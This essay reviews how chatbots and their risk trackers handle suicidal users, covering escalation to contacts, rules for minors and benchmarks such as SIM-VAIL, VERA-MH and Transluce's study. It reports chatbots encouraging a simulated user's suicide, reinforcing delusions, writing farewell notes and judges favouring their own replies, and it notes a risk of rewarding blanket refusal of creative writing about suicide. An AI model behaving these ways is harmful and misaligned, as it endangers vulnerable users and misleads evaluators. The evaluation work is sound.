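Before the last step, a trained person should enter the chat, introduce themselves and try to gain the user's cooperation, as a crisis counsellor would. If an attempt is under way, they should do this while a colleague calls an ambulance. Few chatbot companies are likely to have staff who can do this at any hour. Those that don't could arrange for a crisis line to take over the conversation, with the user's agreement where possible.

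An ambulance also needs an address. Samaritans and Self Injury Support use only what callers have chosen to tell them, while a chatbot company may hold an address that the user gave for billing. That address may be years out of date, so the police could go to the wrong home. A company that intends to use such records in an emergency should say so when people sign up, and the clinician should ask the user where they are before relying on the records.

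Anyone contacted should get only the information they need. The *Confidentiality policy* of Compassion in Dying, a British charity, limits disclosures without consent to relevant and identifying details. An ambulance crew may need to know what the person has done and whether anyone else is in the home, but not what the person wrote about their marriage.

Scaling back the response needs as much care as escalating it. A quiet hour doesn't show that the danger has passed, so the chatbot should ask what has changed. If a contact has received a message, the user should be able to have the company send a follow-up saying they have talked and are safer. After any emergency call, a supervisor should review the decision within a few days, as the 988 policy requires. The user should also be able to give their own account, because otherwise the company will hear about the deaths it failed to prevent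 but not about the emergency visits that did harm.

Sometimes the person in danger is someone other than the user, as when a user writes that her flatmate is talking about suicide. The 988 guide suggests that counsellors set up a three-way call or ask the third party to stay with the person at risk. A chatbot can similarly help the user decide what to say to her flatmate and whom to ring if the conversation goes badly. The company shouldn't contact the flatmate's family or the police based on her message alone, because it can't check the story and she is much better placed to act.

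### Different rules for minors

For users under 18, a parent or guardian normally replaces the contact chosen in advance, and can be involved on weaker evidence. Parents are responsible for their child's care and can do things a friend can't, such as arranging treatment or staying home from work. Stated suicidal intent should be enough for a reviewer to consider an alert, even if the teenager objects. If the teenager expresses only passive suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should first offer to help them tell an adult themselves.

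Before the alert goes out, the chatbot should tell the teenager about it, explain what it will contain, and ask which adult they would rather involve. If the teenager says a parent hurts them, that parent shouldn't get the alert. The reviewer should look for another trusted adult or a child protection service instead, so the company needs arrangements with such services wherever it offers the product to children. If a teenager is in immediate danger and no safe adult answers, the company should call emergency services.

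A company often doesn't know how old a user is. If someone who claims to be 25 mentions a maths test and being grounded, the chatbot can ask their age and explain that the answer will help it find the right kind of help. If they still say 25, the reviewer may have no parent to contact, so it makes sense to follow the adult ladder and offer services that also accept young people.

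## Test the system before and after release

A company that lets a tracker alert reviewers or parents should know how often the tracker misses danger, how late it responds, and how many people its false alarms affect. Published chatbot tests cover only part of this, because they mostly score the chatbot's replies, not the tracker's alerts. The measures below are a proposal for testing the rest.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
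|---|---|---|
| Turns until detection | User messages between the first one that clinicians think called for a question and the system's response to it | The average looks better if it leaves out cases the system never detected |
| Missed cases | Share of conversations with real risk in which the system never responds to it | Dividing by all conversations makes the rate look tiny |
| False alerts | Alerts per 1,000 conversations without risk | A test made up of crises has too few ordinary conversations |
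| Withdrawal | Fewer invitations to say more, or more refusals, after a disclosure | Replies may become less open in any long chat, so harmless chats of the same length are needed for comparison |
| Referral completed | Share of referred people who reached someone | Displaying a number isn't a completed referral |
| Unneeded escalation | Share of reviews, messages to contacts and emergency visits that a milder step could have replaced | Some of the harm is visible only to the user |
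| Recovery after an alert | Time until normal conversation resumes once the danger has passed, and how often it resumes too early | A timer can end an alert while the person is still in danger |

Delays, missed cases and false alerts have to be considered together, because a system that raised an alert at everyone's first message would have no delays or missed cases but many false alerts. Suppose that 1,000 conversations include ten with a person at risk. One tracker catches nine of the ten, typically two messages late, and raises five false alerts. Another catches all ten immediately but raises 200 false alerts. The second tracker may be better if an alert only makes the system check its replies more strictly, but the first is better if an alert sends a message to a family member.

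### Why single prompts aren't enough

A test with one prompt and one reply can't produce most of these numbers, because there is no earlier remark for the model to overlook and no later conversation in which it could recover. Anthropic reports that three models it released in 2025 responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm. Even if a model maintained the 98.6% rate throughout a long conversation and its errors were independent, someone who sent 50 such messages would have about an even chance of getting at least one bad reply.

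Models may also do worse in long conversations. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* describes tests, many of them on teenagers' accounts, in which chatbots handled brief, explicit exchanges fairly well but handled long ones much worse.

A developer can test whether a chatbot uses context by putting the same request after different histories. The woman's request for cat-feeding instructions could come right after her two worrying remarks, three weeks after them in a new chat, or after a discussion of holiday flights. A good tracker would lead the chatbot to ask about suicide in the first two versions and just write the instructions in the third. A fourth version, in which she explains the hospital appointment and gets through it, would test whether the alert ends.

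### How concern builds over a conversation

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test that tracks chatbots' behaviour from one reply to the next. A language model plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or making suffering seem noble. The model played each of the 30 resulting profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

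A second model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk, including overall concern, responses to self-harm, agreement with harmful beliefs, and encouragement of dependence. At least 518 of the 810 conversations (64%) included a reply that scored 7 or more for overall concern. Results varied widely among the nine chatbots, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing best and Grok 4 worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

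Concern rose as conversations went on, quickly with users who had mania or psychosis and more slowly with depressed users. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four types:

- **Low risk:** concern hardly rose.
- **Gradual escalation:** concern built up from one reply to the next.
- **Early escalation:** concern appeared soon after the first exchange and stayed high.
- **Recovery:** concern rose and then fell.

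These types overlap considerably. The four groups scored 0.32 on a scale where 1 means complete separation, and a division into three scored almost the same, at 0.31. The curves also describe the chatbot's behaviour rather than how much danger the user is in. They are still useful to a developer, because a chatbot that escalates gradually may never write a single reply bad enough to trigger an alarm.

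The rise doesn't prove that length alone makes chatbots worse, because the simulated user was told to provoke a failure and may have pushed harder as the conversation went on. In one of the study's experiments, the researchers replaced the user's message just before a bad reply with a calmer one, and the new reply was much less concerning. This supports the explanation that the user was pushing harder, since it shows that the chatbots were reacting strongly to what the user had just written.

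In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower for concern on a ten-point scale than without the change. The improvement was small, but it didn't fade noticeably over those five replies, so correcting a chatbot early seems worthwhile.

A reviewer for the journal noted in the published *Peer Review File* that some users, especially in recent tragedies, exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Ten exchanges can't represent conversations that long. An April 2026 preprint by Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London comes somewhat closer, with conversations of more than 100 turns. According to Tech and Business' *Study finds major chatbots vary widely in safety*, they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and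 Claude Opus 4.5 with a simulated user, Lee, who was depressed, withdrawn and increasingly out of touch with reality.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Grok encouraged Lee's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 identified the warning signs and tried to steer him away from his delusions. So a long conversation doesn't make every model fail. But Lee is one character with one kind of crisis, and a model that did well with him might do badly with a depressed user who has no delusions.

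A simulated user who reacts to the chatbot also gives each model a slightly different test. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) avoided this by sending the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, to 15 models. That makes the models easier to compare, but the scripted user can't respond when a model asks a good question. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message. A developer would have to decide in advance whether to count that as withdrawal.

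### Who judges the replies

VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. Belli and colleagues wrote its 100 characters for a language model to play, 90 of them at low, medium or high risk and ten at no risk. They recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each character. Simulated users can leave if the chatbot stops being useful, and many did, apparently out of frustration.

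Another model then judges whether the chatbot:

1. noticed signs of risk;
2. asked about them;
3. guided the person to human help;
4. was supportive;
5. was honest about the limits of AI and avoided encouraging harm.

The judge answers up to 35 specific questions, starting with those about the most serious faults. One serious fault is enough for that part of the test to get the worst rating, "High Potential for Harm".

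*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge with clinicians, using an earlier version with ten characters. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1. Agreement between the main judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

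These are high figures for this field. In the SIM-VAIL study, pairs of doctors who scored the same reply for concern agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.41), and the clinicians who rated messages as safe or unsafe for DistressBench hardly agreed. The VERA-MH clinicians answered specific questions, had trained together, and all worked for Spring Health. Their agreement shows that a clear checklist gives consistent ratings, but clinicians elsewhere might still disagree with the checklist.

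The judge also missed some of the worst behaviour, giving the worst rating in only 77% to 85% of the cases where the clinicians did, depending on the model used as the judge. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst, so developers should read the disputed conversations and not just average the scores.

In half of the 90 conversations, GPT-4o judged that the chatbot failed to find out whether the user was suicidal or in immediate danger. The failure rate must have been higher among users at risk, since some of the characters were not at risk. Newer models may do better, but asking directly is so basic that every developer should report this rate separately.

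#### Whether simulated users are realistic

The clinicians in the VERA-MH study gave the simulated users' problems a median rating of 4 out of 5 for realism, but gave the way the users wrote only a 3. Some clinicians said the users repeated themselves, and Spring Health has since changed how it generates conversations to reduce the repetition. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study gave higher ratings, with 80% of the messages they read getting a 4 or a 5. But each doctor saw only one message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't have noticed repetition.

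A simulated user may also fail to follow its instructions. The clinicians' ratings of how openly the user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. Their ratings of the user's risk matched 71.6% of the time, and those that didn't match were usually lower than instructed. If a developer counts missed cases using the instructions alone, the count will include conversations in which the user never showed the risk. Clinicians should label what appears in the text, message by message.

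### Where newer models still fail

The nonprofit Transluce published the largest of these tests on 31 August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and many were deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

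Recent models almost never encouraged suicide or directly helped with it, and guided people to human support more often than older models did. The recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with stories about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study*, a model might urge someone to seek support and still supply the harmful writing they had asked for in the same reply. Transluce treats creative writing about suicide as a grey area, since many people write about suicide without being suicidal. A test should therefore also include requests from novelists, or it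 will reward chatbots that refuse all creative writing about suicide.

The company Mpathic found a similar weakness in May 2026 with its benchmark, mPACT. Almost all the models had trouble with subtler signs of risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. For the suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, in which trained psychologists talked to the chatbots. Of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. Mpathic has a commercial interest in both the problem and the solution, because leading AI labs pay it to improve how their models handle conversations like these.

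### Why the results differ

| Test | User | Length | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | Model trying to provoke a failure | Up to 10 exchanges | Nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
| VERA-MH | Model playing one of 100 characters | Up to 30 turns | Four, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 |
| Transluce | Model playing one of 157 users, many of them difficult cases | About 20 messages on average | 77 versions, up to July 2026 |
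| mPACT | Trained psychologists | 10 to 15 turns | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Simulated user with delusions | More than 100 turns | Five, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |

Transluce and Mpathic found that models handle an obvious crisis better than a subtle one. Claude models did well in SIM-VAIL, mPACT and Lee's study, while Grok did badly in SIM-VAIL and Lee's study. These tests used different users and methods, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any one score.

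Some of the differences come from model versions. GPT-5 came a distant second to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SIM-VAIL, whereas mPACT rated the later GPT-5.2 favourably. Others come from the users and from what the researchers counted. SIM-VAIL found seriously concerning replies in most conversations, while Transluce found almost no encouragement of suicide in recent models. But the SIM-VAIL users were trying to cause failures, which included behaviour much milder than encouraging suicide, such as agreeing with a harmful belief. Neither result shows how often an ordinary user gets a bad reply.

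The choice of judge also affects the scores. Claude models played the user and judged the replies in most of SIM-VAIL, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average concern score of 1.02, almost the lowest possible. When GPT-5 took over both roles, that average rose to 1.9, which was still lower than any other chatbot's score in the main test. Because the user and the judge changed together, it isn't clear which caused the rise. In a separate check, models gave their own replies better scores than other models gave those same replies.

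The scoring rule can change the ranking too. Suppose a reply gives the right crisis line but also says something dangerous. VERA-MH gives the reply the worst rating for the dangerous part, whatever else the reply gets right. A weighted checklist such as DistressBench's gives one total, which includes credit for the crisis line. If a developer reports only a total, readers may not see that some replies were dangerous.

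To find out why a score has changed, a developer should change one thing at a time. It can have a second judge rate the stored conversations, run the same model with a different simulated user, and keep an old model as a fixed comparison.

SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH also test models through the developer interface, without the banners, memory and alerts in the consumer apps. Transluce had special access to study the difference, and found that the apps weren't generally safer apart from their resource banners. So the published scores may be a fair guide to what a chatbot writes, but they don't cover a risk record or an alert to a trusted contact. The company has to test those in the finished product.

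### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a system misses nobody in a test of 600 conversations. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.5%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a test of 600 conversations finds no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. A system with that miss rate would get through the test without a miss about one time in 20. A single miss would raise the limit to about 0.8%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a miss.

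About 1.2 million ChatGPT users show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, so a 0.5% limit on missed cases would still allow a system to miss about 6,000 of them.

All 600 conversations must involve someone at risk, whereas only six did in the Ash audit's random sample. The conversations must also be independent. Two hundred conversations with 100 simulated characters provide less information than conversations with 200 different people. No number of simulated conversations can rule out failures with kinds of people the simulation leaves out.

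The rule applies to false alerts as well. VERA-MH's recommended settings include only 20 conversations with characters at no risk. A chatbot that raised no false alerts in those 20 could still raise them in about 14% of such conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most tests in this field have focused on emergencies. Before release, a tracker also needs testing on thousands of ordinary conversations, including ones that involve jokes, song lyrics, nursing homework and crime novels.

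### Checks after release

Users will write things that no tester thought of, and models change, so testing has to continue after release. A company should repeat its main tests whenever it updates the model.

Reading only the conversations that the system flagged can reveal false alerts but not missed cases. The company also needs a random sample of the others. In an invented example, a tracker flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and clinicians confirm 600 of them. They also read 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations and find two people at risk. Scaled up, that means about 99 missed cases:

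sensitivity = 600 ÷ (600 + 99) = 86%

But two cases are very few, so the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 360, which puts the sensitivity between 63% and 98%. Clinicians can narrow that range without reading every conversation by reading more of those that scored just below the alert threshold. The calculation then has to give those conversations less weight, because they were more likely to be chosen.

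The clinicians shouldn't know which conversations the system flagged, and at least two should read each difficult conversation separately. Specific questions, such as "Did the chatbot ask about suicide after message 12?", will probably get more consistent answers than "Was this safe?" The VERA-MH team checked its clinicians' agreement after every 30 conversations, and a company could do the same each month to see whether its clinicians' standards are changing.

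This kind of review requires someone to read very private conversations. McBain, who studied how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told 404 Media that companies should allow independent testing and monitoring after release, but also suggested privacy standards such as not retaining data about users' mental health. A company can't fully do both, but it can ask users for permission, remove names and delete the sample after review. People who give permission may still differ from those who refuse, and the people most afraid of exposure are probably underrepresented.

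After a death, a serious injury or an emergency visit, the company should reconstruct what happened. Reviewers need the messages, the model version, the risk record at the time, each alert and when it was sent, and what staff did. They should also look at similar conversations that ended without harm, to guard against hindsight bias. The company should review near misses in the same way, such as an alert sent to a parent whom the child had described as violent.

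Users are the best source of information about unnecessary escalation. After a banner, a human review or a message to a contact, the system can ask them whether the response was appropriate and what it led to. Some people will say that an alert was wrong because they want to hide a crisis, as some Koko users may have done. Others will have left the service after an unwanted police visit and won't see the question. So the company should also contact a random sample of everyone affected, through a channel they agreed to beforehand, and let people complain without using the chatbot. It should publish the number of escalations and the share that reviewers and users considered unnecessary.

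### Linking scores to what happens to people

The biggest gap in this testing is that nobody has linked the scores to what happens to users. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet know whether VERA-MH results carry over to real conversations and outcomes. A chatbot that scores 90% may prevent more suicide attempts than one that scores 70%, but it may also score higher only because of sentences that people in crisis don't read.

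A randomised trial could begin to answer this. A company could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions that clinicians consider safe, for example one that returns to the subject of suicide after an hour and one that waits until the next conversation. Researchers would ask both groups about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and contact with services over the following months. If 5% of users harmed themselves within six months with one version, the trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop to 4% with the other. A company whose chatbot has a billion weekly users could recruit that many people more easily than a hospital could.

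Deaths are too rare to study in a trial of that size, so studying them would require linking conversations to death records, with permission, for far more people. Even in the smaller trial, some participants would stop answering, and some of them might have got worse. The researchers would need permission at the start to check hospital records, or they could wrongly assume that these people had recovered.
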